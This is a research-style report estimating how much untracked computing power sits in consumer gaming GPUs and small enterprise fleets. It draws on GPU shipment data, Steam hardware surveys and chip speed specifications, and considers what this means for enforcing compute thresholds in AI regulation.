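# Untracked computing power in consumer GPUs and small enterprise fleets

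## What counts as untracked compute, and why it matters

Untracked compute is computing hardware whose owner or location no regulator could identify from existing records. It includes gaming graphics cards in homes, workstations, servers in the back rooms of small firms and some university machines. Nearly all of this hardware does its heavy arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on a screen. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and larger, more expensive versions of these chips now fill the data centers where companies train AI models.

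Governments have started to regulate AI by the amount of computation that goes into a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. Such rules are easiest to enforce if the hardware sits in a few large, known places. We need to measure the hardware elsewhere to know whether it adds up to enough to matter, so we start with the units.

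### How training is measured

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures total work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed.

For most language models the total follows from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. In an example from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers,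 training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of each text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

One can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time in seconds and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that a training job turns into useful work. Erben and colleagues put utilization at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s when it stores numbers in 16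 bits. At 40% utilization, a single H100 would need almost six years to train the Commission's small model, and a thousand of them would need a little over two days. The second figure is right only if utilization stays the same as chips are added, which is a reasonable assumption inside one data center but a doubtful one across a thousand homes.

The H100 is also used as a unit of computing speed. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI hardware, converts chips at their highest 8-bit speed instead, so its totals are not exactly comparable. It also warns that such conversions are approximate, since chips differ in memory and software. They are even less reliable for gaming cards, because a stack of them may match an H100 in nominal speed while each card has too little memory (VRAM) to hold more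 than a small model or a small part of a large one.

In a distributed run, machines in many places (the nodes) each train a copy of the model, or part of it, and exchange results over the ordinary internet. Newer methods make these exchanges smaller or less frequent, so a home connection can carry them.

### Why regulators count compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for governing AI through its hardware. AI needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published, but chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and an owner can keep others from using, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Large training runs are also hard to overlook because they need thousands of chips, with power and cooling to match.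 The supply chain is narrow too, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the compute of a run before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists.

There is good evidence that a few companies own most of the computing power in chips built for data centers. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But that estimate leaves out the gaming cards that Nvidia and AMD also sell, so it measures concentration only among the AI chips it counts.

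*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, American and British approaches to enforcement and found that all three relied on figures from developers and had no independent technical way to check that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) outlines a system for monitoring AI training. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory, developers would keep records that could account for each snapshot, and governments would maintain a directory of who owned each chip. The system covers only specialized data-center accelerators, which the paper calls ML chips, and leaves out consumer GPUs such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090.

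Part of the reason was technical. Chips that train one model together must exchange large blocks of numbers, and the H100 could do this at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090. Shavit thought training at scale on gaming cards seemed possible, but slow and expensive. The other reason was ethical, because policing what people compute on their own machines would mean surveilling private citizens, which Shavit considered highly unacceptable. Sastry and colleagues likewise advised regulators to leave consumer hardware alone as far as possible.

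Shavit acknowledged a drawback of this exemption. Inspectors cannot reliably detect a training run small enough to fit on hardware outside the system, whether gaming cards or older data-center chips that governments cannot find. Estimating untracked compute therefore means, in effect, estimating the smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect.

By 2025 the technical half of the reasoning had weakened. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe methods that cut the need for synchronization between machines, often by a factor of 500. They separate two uses of these methods that policy debates tend to run together. In what they call distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant sites, as large AI companies already do to get around limits on local power supply. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply the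 machines and no central party is in charge. (A "distributed run" in the broader sense, one run over the ordinary internet, can have a coordinator or do without.)

Kryś and colleagues worry more about the decentralised kind. It could give more people access to capable models, and a network without a centre would have no obvious party to hold responsible and no off switch. Both kinds are harder to detect, because a provider who hosts one fragment of a run may see no sign of the rest.

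Kryś and colleagues conclude that compute still matters. The new methods change where the chips can be, but a run still needs as many of them, so companies with huge fleets should stay ahead. They also see possible benefits in decentralisation, which might spread power more widely and could let people contribute private data without handing it over. If models trained this way lag far enough behind the best ones, and defenses keep up, governments may not need to intervene. They left the size of the largest possible decentralised run to future work, and asked for a precise estimate of the computing power that someone could pool from consumer GPUs and from small and medium-sized clusters.

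### Not registered, not located, not observed

An estimate of untracked compute has to specify which chips it counts, because "untracked" can mean several things. A chip is unregistered if no record ties it to an owner. It is unlocated if no record ties it to a place. Its use is unobserved if only the operator knows what it is computing.

Even the most closely watched chips can have a known owner but an unknown location. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a company, but the facilities it had identified held only 15% of the total. That leaves more than 12 million chips with a publicly known owner but no publicly known location. This is one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends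 tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for data centers. Unlike large data centers, small pockets of hardware do not stand out from other buildings.

It makes sense to call hardware untracked only when existing records show neither its owner nor its location, because a regulator who knows one can try to find out the other by asking. Existing records here are those that a regulator already holds or that anyone can look up. An invoice in a reseller's files does not count until somebody obtains it, so a good deal of untracked hardware may be traceable with effort.

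Whether compute counts as untracked doesn't depend on how it is used. A PC that appears in no register counts even if it only ever runs games, and an undeclared training run doesn't make a mapped data center untracked.

Four awkward cases show where the line falls.

A gaming card that a hosting company has mounted in a commercial server rack counts as untracked compute. The building may well be on record, but the card shipped as a retail product and no public document places it in that rack. Such cases should be uncommon because, as Shavit notes, license terms often bar consumer cards from data centers.

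A small firm with an eight-GPU server is the opposite case. If the GPUs are H100s, they are the kind of chip Shavit wanted in the chip directory, but no such directory exists. The server's peak speed is about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, about 12,500 times faster. Ansari considers cloud providers' billing records the most readily available source for monitoring, but they do not cover machines a firm keeps on its own premises. The server is therefore also untracked, although its seller could probably identify the buyer.

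A university cluster on a public ranking of supercomputers is tracked, because anyone can look up its owner and find the campus without much difficulty. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this kind of public information to map large clusters. But a ranking doesn't list the jobs a machine ran last month, so the cluster's use remains unobserved.

When an owner rents out a home PC through an online marketplace, the marketplace has to know what the machine can do, how many hours a customer used it and which account to pay. It therefore has at least an outline of the PC's use. But its records are private and no regulator holds a copy, so the PC remains untracked until an authority asks the marketplace, a known company, for its files. Even then, Ansari's caveat about cloud billing would apply, because each provider's data cover only its own customers and nobody combines them.

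Under this definition, untracked compute includes professional chips in ordinary offices as well as consumer hardware. Each professional chip is far more useful for training a model than a consumer one.

### The argument in four premises

The case for concern runs as follows.

1. The stock of untracked compute is large.
2. It can do useful training.
3. One distributed run could recruit enough of it, and keep it for long enough.
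4. Existing records would not show where it is.

A compute threshold set in FLOP applies wherever the training takes place, so a developer who crossed it on gaming cards would have the same duties as one who crossed it in a data center. But the developer might not report the run, and regulators might not notice it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that training on dispersed hardware could exceed the existing thresholds.

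The first premise is the easiest to believe but supports the argument least on its own, because a worldwide sum of FLOP/s assumes that every machine is switched on, offered by a willing owner and working on the same job. The second premise discounts that sum for memory, slow connections and low utilization. The third discounts it again, probably by more, for owners who never join and for churn, the rate at which machines leave a run and others replace them.

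Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) casts doubt on the third premise. Epoch AI judges frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but thinks it unlikely that decentralized projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. As of the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousand times less compute than the biggest models. But a run could trail the leading companies by a wide margin and still exceed a legal compute threshold, because frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year while the threshold stays fixed until somebody amends it. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can reach, insofar as enforcement depends on large data centers.

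The premises also have to hold for the same machines, and they may not. A small firm's server is good at training, but it was bought through an invoiced business sale, which makes it easier to trace. A gaming card in a bedroom is much harder to trace but much worse at training. If few machines are both hard to trace and good at training, a large total proves little.

The list also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else would reveal the run. Erben and colleagues name two sources of evidence that do not require knowing where the chips are: employees who report a violation, and the finished model's performance, from which a regulator can roughly estimate its training compute. Recruitment is a third, because a project that needs thousands of strangers to lend their computers has to tell them it exists. The larger a volunteer run is, the harder it is to keep secret, even if no one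 could list the machines in it.

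## How many gaming graphics cards are in use

Nobody counts the graphics cards in use. Manufacturers know how many they ship but not how long buyers keep them. One method of estimating the total adds up past sales and subtracts the cards that owners have probably retired. Another extrapolates from a survey of PC gamers. Their results differ by tens of millions of cards, mostly because neither the lifetime of a card nor the number of gamers is well known.

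### Adding up shipments

The sales method estimates the number of cards in use (the installed base) by adding new cards as they ship and subtracting old ones as they go out of use. Its simplest form assumes that every card lasts the same number of years, so the installed base today is every card shipped within that many years.

The shipment figures come from Jon Peddie Research (JPR), a market-analysis firm that has tracked separate graphics cards, which the trade calls add-in boards, since 1987. JPR sells its full data, so outsiders have to piece the yearly series together from press releases and news reports. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives 44.8 million boards for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second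 quarter, up 10%, which implies about 11.4 million for the first. JPR's total for 2024 comes from 3DTested's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market*, its totals for 2021 and 2022 from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low*, and its total for 2020 from GraphicSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*.

That leaves 2018, 2019 and 2023 without figures. TechPowerUp put growth in 2024 at 6%, which implies sales of about 33 million cards in 2023. Sales in 2019 can only be narrowed to a range. The 37.9 million cards sold in 2022 were the lowest total on record at the time, so the 2019 total must have been higher. But in 2019 Nvidia sold fewer than the 30.3 million cards it sold in 2022, and AMD sold about 10 million, so the total can't have been much above 40 million. The figure for 2018 is an assumption, but it has little effect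 because the sums below include at most one quarter of that year.

| Year | Boards shipped (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 40 | assumed |
| 2019 | about 39 | between 37.9 and roughly 40 |
| 2020 | 42 | JPR |
| 2021 | 49.2 | JPR |
| 2022 | 37.9 | JPR |
| 2023 | about 33 | worked back from 2024 |
| 2024 | 34.7 | JPR |
| 2025 | 44.8 | JPR |
| 2026, to September | 35.1 | sum of three quarters |

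Counting back from the end of September 2026 gives these totals:

| Assumed lifetime | Counts boards shipped since | Boards in use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | October 2022 | about 155 million |
| 6 years | October 2020 | about 245 million |
| 8 years | October 2018 | about 325 million |

Some cards fail after two years and others last twelve. This variation makes little difference to the total when sales are fairly steady, because the number in use is then roughly average yearly shipments multiplied by average lifetime. Shipments averaged 40 million a year from 2019 to 2025, so each extra year of assumed average lifetime adds about 40 million cards, a much larger effect than that of any gap in the shipment data.

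Resale doesn't affect the sum, since a second-hand card is still in use. The sum does include unsold cards, because JPR counts a board when it ships, not when it is installed. It also includes some boards that no gamer ever owned, since JPR's add-in boards include cards for servers, workstations, scientific instruments and cryptocurrency mining, according to Digital Trends' *GPU shipments increased by 25% in 2021, raising questions about shortage*.

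### How soft the published figures are

JPR issued two releases, a week apart, that give different figures for desktop board shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, reported a 4% fall from the second quarter, while the later release reported a 9.9% fall. From a base of 12.5 million boards, third-quarter shipments would be 12.0 million using the first figure and 11.3 million using the second.

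The disagreement also affects the estimate for laptops. The earlier release also reported that discrete graphics chips for PCs, which are separate from the main processor, fell 8.4% across desktops and laptops combined. Laptop chips must therefore have fallen by more than 8.4% if boards fell 4%, or by less than 8.4% if boards fell 9.9%.

At least one published number is almost certainly a mistake. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, gave an attach rate (boards shipped per desktop processor shipped) of 162% for the third quarter of 2025. The same release lists shipments of 12.0 million boards and 19.2 million processors, which gives a rate of 63%.

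JPR's forecasts of the installed base have moved much further. In late 2024, the firm expected 119 million boards in use by 2028, according to GFreeman's TechPowerUp news post *JPR*. In December 2025 it expected 152 million by 2029. The next quarterly release, which I-Connect007 reprinted, raised that to 172 million for the same year, and by September 2026 the forecast was 193 million for 2030. The increase from 152 to 172 million is odd because JPR had also lowered its sales forecast, from a decline of 0.7% a year to one of 5.9%. Falling sales should mean fewer cards in use, unless JPR had raised its starting point or decided that people keep cards longer. JPR doesn't explain the change in the releases.

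They don't give JPR's assumed lifetime either, but dividing each forecast installed base by the accompanying yearly sales forecast gives a rough estimate. The forecast of 193 million for 2030 goes with sales of a little over 40 million a year, which implies a lifetime of four and a half to five years. The 119 million forecast implies almost exactly four years. On JPR's assumptions, then, between 155 and 200 million boards should be in use today.

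### The memory shortage of 2026

Graphics cards need memory chips, and in 2026 AI data centers were buying so many that prices rose sharply. At first this increased card shipments, which rose 10% in the second quarter, normally a weak one. Peddie thought buyers were rushing to get ahead of further price rises, which he also blamed on the war in Iran. Shipments then fell in the third quarter, which is normally strong. Peddie attributed the drop to cards and PCs becoming too expensive for many buyers, gamers having already bought early, and a lack of new products.

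Board shipments in the first nine months of 2026 were still about 7% higher than in the same months of 2025. Earlier in the year, Peddie had expected the PC and board market to shrink by almost 10% in 2026. For board shipments to fall that much, the fourth-quarter total would have to be about 5 million, less than half the third quarter's.

JPR now expects a longer slump, with 33.6 million cards shipped in 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025. The number of cards in use would shrink much more slowly than sales. If shipments decline smoothly to that level and cards last six years, about 225 million would be in use at the end of 2028, down from 245 million now. The actual fall may be smaller, because people who can't afford a new card tend to keep the old one.

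### Gaming laptops

JPR's board count excludes laptops, many of which have a discrete graphics chip. Public figures for these chips are scarce. APH Networks' *Desktop GPU Sales Hit 20-Year Low*, quoting Tom's Hardware on JPR's data, reports that about 6.9 million desktop boards and a similar number of discrete laptop chips shipped in the third quarter of 2022. At that rate, manufacturers would ship about 28 million laptop chips a year, and about 110 million would be in use if each lasted four years.

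That figure is probably too high for gaming laptops. It extrapolates from a single quarter, and manufacturers also put small discrete chips in laptops that aren't bought for gaming. It is best treated as an upper limit.

### Scaling up the Steam survey

Steam is the largest online store for PC games, and its owner, Valve, surveys users' hardware every month. Valve publishes the results as percentages, so turning them into numbers of cards requires a number of users:

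cards of a given type ≈ monthly Steam users × share of surveyed machines with that type

Valve last announced Steam's monthly users in 2021, when there were 132 million. Carless, in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, worked out a newer figure from two pieces of public data. EU law requires Valve to disclose its number of users there, and it reported 31.1 million for the second half of 2025. Valve also publishes a map of Steam's download traffic, from which Carless estimated that the EU accounts for 15.7% of the total. If the EU's share of users matches its share of traffic, Steam has about 198 million users (31.1 million ÷ 0.157).

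The weak point is the assumption that people everywhere download about the same amount. If the EU's true share of users were 14%, the total would be 222 million, and at 18% it would be 173 million. Carless also scaled up the 2021 total in proportion to the number of people logged in at once, which grew from about 25 million in 2021 to about 40 million in late 2025. This gives about 210 million, which is reassuringly close to the first estimate, though it assumes that people stay logged in for as long as they did in 2021.

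The full table that Valve (2026) published for September lists every graphics chip with a share above roughly 0.15%. Its entries add up to about 67% of machines with a separate card, 13% with a chip labeled as a laptop model, and 11% with only integrated graphics, which are built into the main processor. The remaining 9% are listed only as "Other". For 198 million users, these shares amount to 133 million separate cards, 26 million gaming laptops and 17 million machines with unidentified graphics. The laptop figure is a minimum, because Nvidia gave its older laptop chips the same names as its desktop cards.

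The table also helps check estimates of how long cards last. Chips from generations launched in 2019 or earlier were in about 15% of all the machines, or 19% of those with an identifiable discrete chip. If every card lasted four years, almost none of these would still be in use. If every card lasted eight years, cards shipped before 2021 would make up 28% of the stock. A uniform lifetime of seven years gives 18%, but so does an average lifetime of five years if owners retire cards at an even rate over ten years, which is closer to how people behave.

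A card's model is only a rough guide to its age, because manufacturers kept selling some old models for years. Nvidia even re-released the 2021 RTX 3060 in 2026, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*. Still, an average lifespan of four to six years fits both the survey and JPR's forecasts, and eight years looks too long.

### Why the survey swings

Valve invites randomly chosen users to take part in its Steam Hardware Survey (Lilly, 2026, *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*). People who agree may differ from people who decline. Nobody outside Valve can correct for this because, according to Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack*, the company publishes neither the sample size nor a breakdown by region.

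Shifts in the survey's regional mix cause its most visible errors. In February 2026, the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese jumped by almost 31 percentage points, and the share with Nvidia's RTX 5070, a mid-range card launched in 2025, rose by 6.55 points. Taken literally, the second increase would mean that 13 million people acquired an RTX 5070 that month. JPR has not recorded that many boards, across all models, in any quarter of 2025 or 2026.

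The September table shows a smaller swing of the same kind. The Chinese-language share rose from 24% in August to 31%, and the RTX 5070's share rose from 3.6% to 5.9%. The August language figure is probably more accurate, because Carless's traffic data also give China 24% of users. *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) lists the RTX 5070 back at 3.78% in October, tied with the RTX 3060. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that it then took the lead in November with 3.68%. That share corresponds to about 7.3 million cards, compared with 11.6 million using September's share.

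The figures for VRAM, the memory on the card, have an additional problem because Valve has changed how it measures them. In February it fixed a reporting bug, and from then on a machine with several graphics chips reported only the one with the most memory, according to Saha (2026) in *Steam addresses issue misrepresenting VRAM data in hardware surveys*. In July, 16 GB became the most common size, at 25.9% of machines, even though few popular cards have that much. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, suspected that the survey was counting system memory that integrated graphics can borrow. By November the shares looked very different, and GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie* concluded that Valve had probably changed its categories again.

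| VRAM | September 2026 | November 2026 | November share of 198 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 26.71% | 35.01% | 69 million |
| 12 GB | 13.06% | 20.81% | 41 million |
| 16 GB | 27.21% | 17.07% | 34 million |
| 24 GB | 5.50% | 2.32% | 4.6 million |

The November figures are more believable. Only three chips named in the September table have 24 GB (the RTX 3090, the RTX 4090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX), and together they account for 1.4% of machines. A few rarer models could raise that to November's 2.3%, but probably not to September's 5.5%. Using the November share lowers the estimated number of 24 GB machines from about 11 million to fewer than 5 million.

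Multiplying users by shares also counts one machine per user. This misses one of the two graphics chips when someone has a desktop and a laptop, and it can count a single card several times when family members with separate accounts share a PC.

### What neither method counts well

Sharing is most extreme in internet cafés, where dozens of people may log in to the same PC in a month and each adds to Steam's user count. The shipment method counts café cards correctly, since each card ships once, but it also counts cards left in drawers as in use until their assumed lifetime ends. The survey excludes those cards, along with the cards of people who don't use Steam.

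Cards bought for mining could make the shipment-based estimate too high. Miners bought heavily in 2021, the best year in the table, but nobody knows how many of that year's cards they took. Tom's Hardware guessed "a lot of them" in *Graphics Card Shipments Grew Nearly 30% to 50 Million Units in 2021*. If miners ran those cards until they failed, the six-year estimate is too high by millions, but it stands if they sold them to gamers, as many did, because the cards may still be running.

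Neither count of cards includes game consoles, although they contain similar graphics chips. Sony's PlayStation Network alone had 125 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Carless, including some who play on PCs. The totals here leave consoles out because their makers control what software runs on them.

Sales imply about 155 million separate cards in use if cards last four years, and the Steam survey implies 150 million if all the unidentified machines contain a card. A six-year lifetime raises the sales estimate to 245 million, which is high but possible. It would mean that nearly 100 million cards are in offices, cafés and drawers or belong to people who don't use Steam. Estimates for gaming laptops range from 26 million, based on the survey, to 110 million, based on sales. The total is therefore between 175 million and 355 million gaming GPUs. A reasonable middle estimate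 is 250 million, with about 200 million separate cards and 50 million laptops.

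## How much training power those cards hold

To estimate the total computing power of 250 million gaming GPUs, we need their average speed. This is hard to pin down because each card's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic it does. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5070 at 988 trillion operations per second, but the card reaches at most about 62 trillion in ordinary AI training, which uses a different kind of arithmetic.

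### Why one card has several speeds

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units, called cores. On each tick of the chip's clock, a core can multiply two numbers and add a third, which counts as two operations. Nvidia's RTX 3060 has 3,584 cores and runs at up to 1.78 billion ticks per second, so its peak speed is 3,584 × 2 × 1.78 × 10^9, or about 13 × 10^12 FLOP/s (13 teraFLOP/s). This speed is for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which games mostly use.

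Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Nvidia's gaming cards have had separate units for this since 2018. These units trade precision for speed, running roughly twice as fast each time the number of bits per number is halved, from 16 to 8 to 4. Most training uses 16-bit numbers, though the largest AI companies now also train with 8-bit ones. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models.

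Nvidia's gaming cards multiply matrices at half speed when they keep running totals in 32 bits, as training software normally does. Multiplying matrices means adding up thousands of products, and the running total needs more precision than the products do. For example, a 16-bit total that has reached 2,048 can't register the addition of 1, because the usual 16-bit format can't represent 2,049. Data-center chips can keep 32-bit totals at full speed, and so can professional cards that Nvidia sells with the same chips as its gaming cards.

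The last doubling comes from sparsity. If two of every four weights in a model are zero, newer matrix units can skip those multiplications, and Nvidia often advertises the resulting speed. A model in training doesn't normally have that pattern of zeros, so the gain rarely applies to training.

The table below gives peak speeds in teraFLOP/s, without sparsity, from Nvidia's architecture papers and product specifications.

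| Card | Memory | Ordinary 32-bit | 16-bit matrix, 32-bit sums | 16-bit matrix, 16-bit sums | 8-bit matrix | 4-bit matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | 13 | 25 | 51 | 102 | 204 |
| RTX 4060 | 8 GB | 15 | 30 | 60 | 121 | 242 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 31 | 62 | 123 | 247 | 494 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 83 | 165 | 330 | 661 | 1,321 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 105 | 210 | 419 | 838 | 1,676 |
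| H100 | 80 GB | 67 | 989 | 989 | 1,979 | none |

The RTX 3060's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds and the two RTX 40 cards' 4-bit speeds are for whole-number arithmetic only, which is of little use in training.

The RTX 5070's advertised 988 trillion operations per second is its 4-bit speed doubled for sparsity. The speed that matters for ordinary training, shown in the fourth column, is one-sixteenth of that.

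How a gaming card compares with an H100 also depends on the number format. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an RTX 5090 is more than 50% faster than an H100. In 16-bit training, it runs at about a fifth of the H100's speed, and an RTX 5070 runs at about a sixteenth. The estimates below use speeds for 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums because that is how most people would train on these cards.

Compared by 8-bit speed, as in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, an RTX 5070 would count as an eighth of an H100, twice its share in 16-bit training. Epoch AI says the choice of precision rarely matters, because the speeds of most chips rise in proportion as the number of bits falls. That holds for data-center chips but not for gaming cards, whose peak speeds usually assume the less precise sums.

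### An estimate from 2023

An early attempt at a worldwide total, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), started from money instead of a count of cards. For each year it multiplied three numbers and then added up the years:

capacity = dollars spent on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share of GPUs still working

The spending figures came from consulting firms' estimates of the GPU market for 2017 to 2022. AI Impacts filled in the other years by assuming slow growth before 2017 and fast growth after 2022. For speed per dollar, it used a trend that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted in 2022 to a database of GPUs, with speed measured in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It assumed that GPUs last six years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half.

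The resulting estimate was 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The lower bound of 1.40 × 10^21 comes from assuming that GPUs last three years, as they had in one supercomputer, and match the speed per dollar of machine-learning GPUs. The upper bound of 7.71 × 10^21 comes from assuming the best speed per dollar on the market and that every GPU sold since 2010 still worked. Google's AI chips (TPUs) added less than 1%.

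As a check, AI Impacts calculated that training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, used about 0.01% of the total for 64 days, which seemed plausible. The test is weak because the estimate's lower bound would have given 0.03% and its upper bound 0.006%, and neither looks absurd.

The inputs were also weak. The market reports are behind paywalls, so AI Impacts couldn't see exactly what they covered. A sample from one report suggests that it counted revenue from integrated graphics, including the graphics in Apple's devices. The six-year lifetime is based on anecdotes. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that its speeds were probably peak speeds, which real programs don't reach.

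For estimating untracked compute, the biggest drawback of the AI Impacts total is that it combines gaming and data-center GPUs. Epoch AI's history of Nvidia's data-center chips can't be used to separate them. Its total for early 2023 is 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about a quarter of the AI Impacts figure, but the two totals can't be in the same units. Most of Epoch AI's total comes from the generation of the A100, the H100's predecessor. The A100 performs 19.5 teraFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At that speed, supplying that generation's share would take 43 million A100s, but Epoch AI's sales data show only about 760,000 sold between the start of 2022 and March 2023.

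Even three million A100s would have made up only about 1.5% of the AI Impacts total at 32 bits, so nearly all of that total must have come from gaming cards, workstation cards and integrated graphics. The 1.5% share greatly understates how much data-center chips mattered to AI, because their advantage lies in their matrix units, which a 32-bit measure leaves out.

### A new estimate from the Steam survey

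The following estimate is original to this report. It multiplies the number of gaming GPUs in use by an average speed based on the mix of machines in Valve's Steam survey.

Memory size stands in for speed because cards with more memory are usually faster and Valve publishes the share of each size. The typical speeds in the table are judgments based on the models that come with each amount of memory. Cards with 12 GB, for instance, range from the RTX 3060 at 25 teraFLOP/s to models slightly faster than the RTX 5070.

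| Memory | Share of Steam machines, November 2026 | Assumed typical speed (teraFLOP/s) | Share of total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 30 | 26% |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | 50 | 26% |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 80 | 34% |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 130 | 8% |
| Other sizes | about 14% | 15 | 5% |

The calculation leaves out the remaining 11% or so of machines, which have only integrated graphics. The rest average about 44 teraFLOP/s. Machines with 16 GB or 24 GB of memory are a little over a fifth of those counted but provide about 42% of their combined speed.

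About 175 million of the 250 million gaming GPUs are in the Steam count. The other 75 million are probably older. If those 75 million average 30 teraFLOP/s, the average for all 250 million is about 40 teraFLOP/s.

| Case | GPUs in use | Average speed (teraFLOP/s) | Total FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 175 million | 30 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 5 million |
| Middle | 250 million | 40 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 10 million |
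| High | 355 million | 50 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 18 million |

The low and high cases are both rather unlikely, because the average speed should be lower if more cards are in use. If 355 million GPUs are in use, many must be old ones that owners kept, which would lower the average. If only 175 million are in use, most belong to active gamers, and the average should be higher than 30.

The speeds assumed for each memory size are a bigger concern. Laptop chips are slower than desktop cards with the same name because they run on less power. Older AMD cards have no matrix units. A machine whose integrated graphics borrow 16 GB of system memory could also be counted in the fastest large group in the table. These problems would each make the estimate too high. Using Epoch AI's 8-bit convention would have a larger effect in the other direction. It would roughly double the middle case to 20 million H100-equivalents,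 although the cards would be no better at training.

The total grows even when sales are flat, because new cards are faster than the ones they replace. If owners buy 40 million cards a year that average 60 teraFLOP/s and retire 40 million that average 20, the stock gains 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 16%. The memory shortage will probably slow this growth if people put off upgrades, as JPR's sales forecast implies.

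These figures also allow a rough comparison with the AI Impacts estimate. On the Nvidia cards in the first table, ordinary 32-bit speed is half the 16-bit training speed, so the middle case is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32 bits. Assuming 16% annual growth, the figure for early 2023 would be 2.9 × 10^21, about a quarter below the AI Impacts estimate and well inside its bounds. The two calculations share few inputs, so their close agreement is somewhat reassuring.

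### Compared with the stock of AI chips

Ten million H100-equivalents was more than all the world's AI chips held at the end of 2024, but it is a modest share today.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but the first version of the data was incomplete for the last months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put sales through the end of that year at about 20 million. Allowing three to six months for installation, Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the time.

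Since these totals leave out gaming GPUs, they barely overlap with the estimate for gaming cards. Epoch AI notes that some people use gaming cards for AI work, but those cards count only toward the gaming estimate here.

The AI stock has grown much faster than the gaming stock. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Its *AI chips* page, updated in November, shows total capacity growing 2.6 times over a year.

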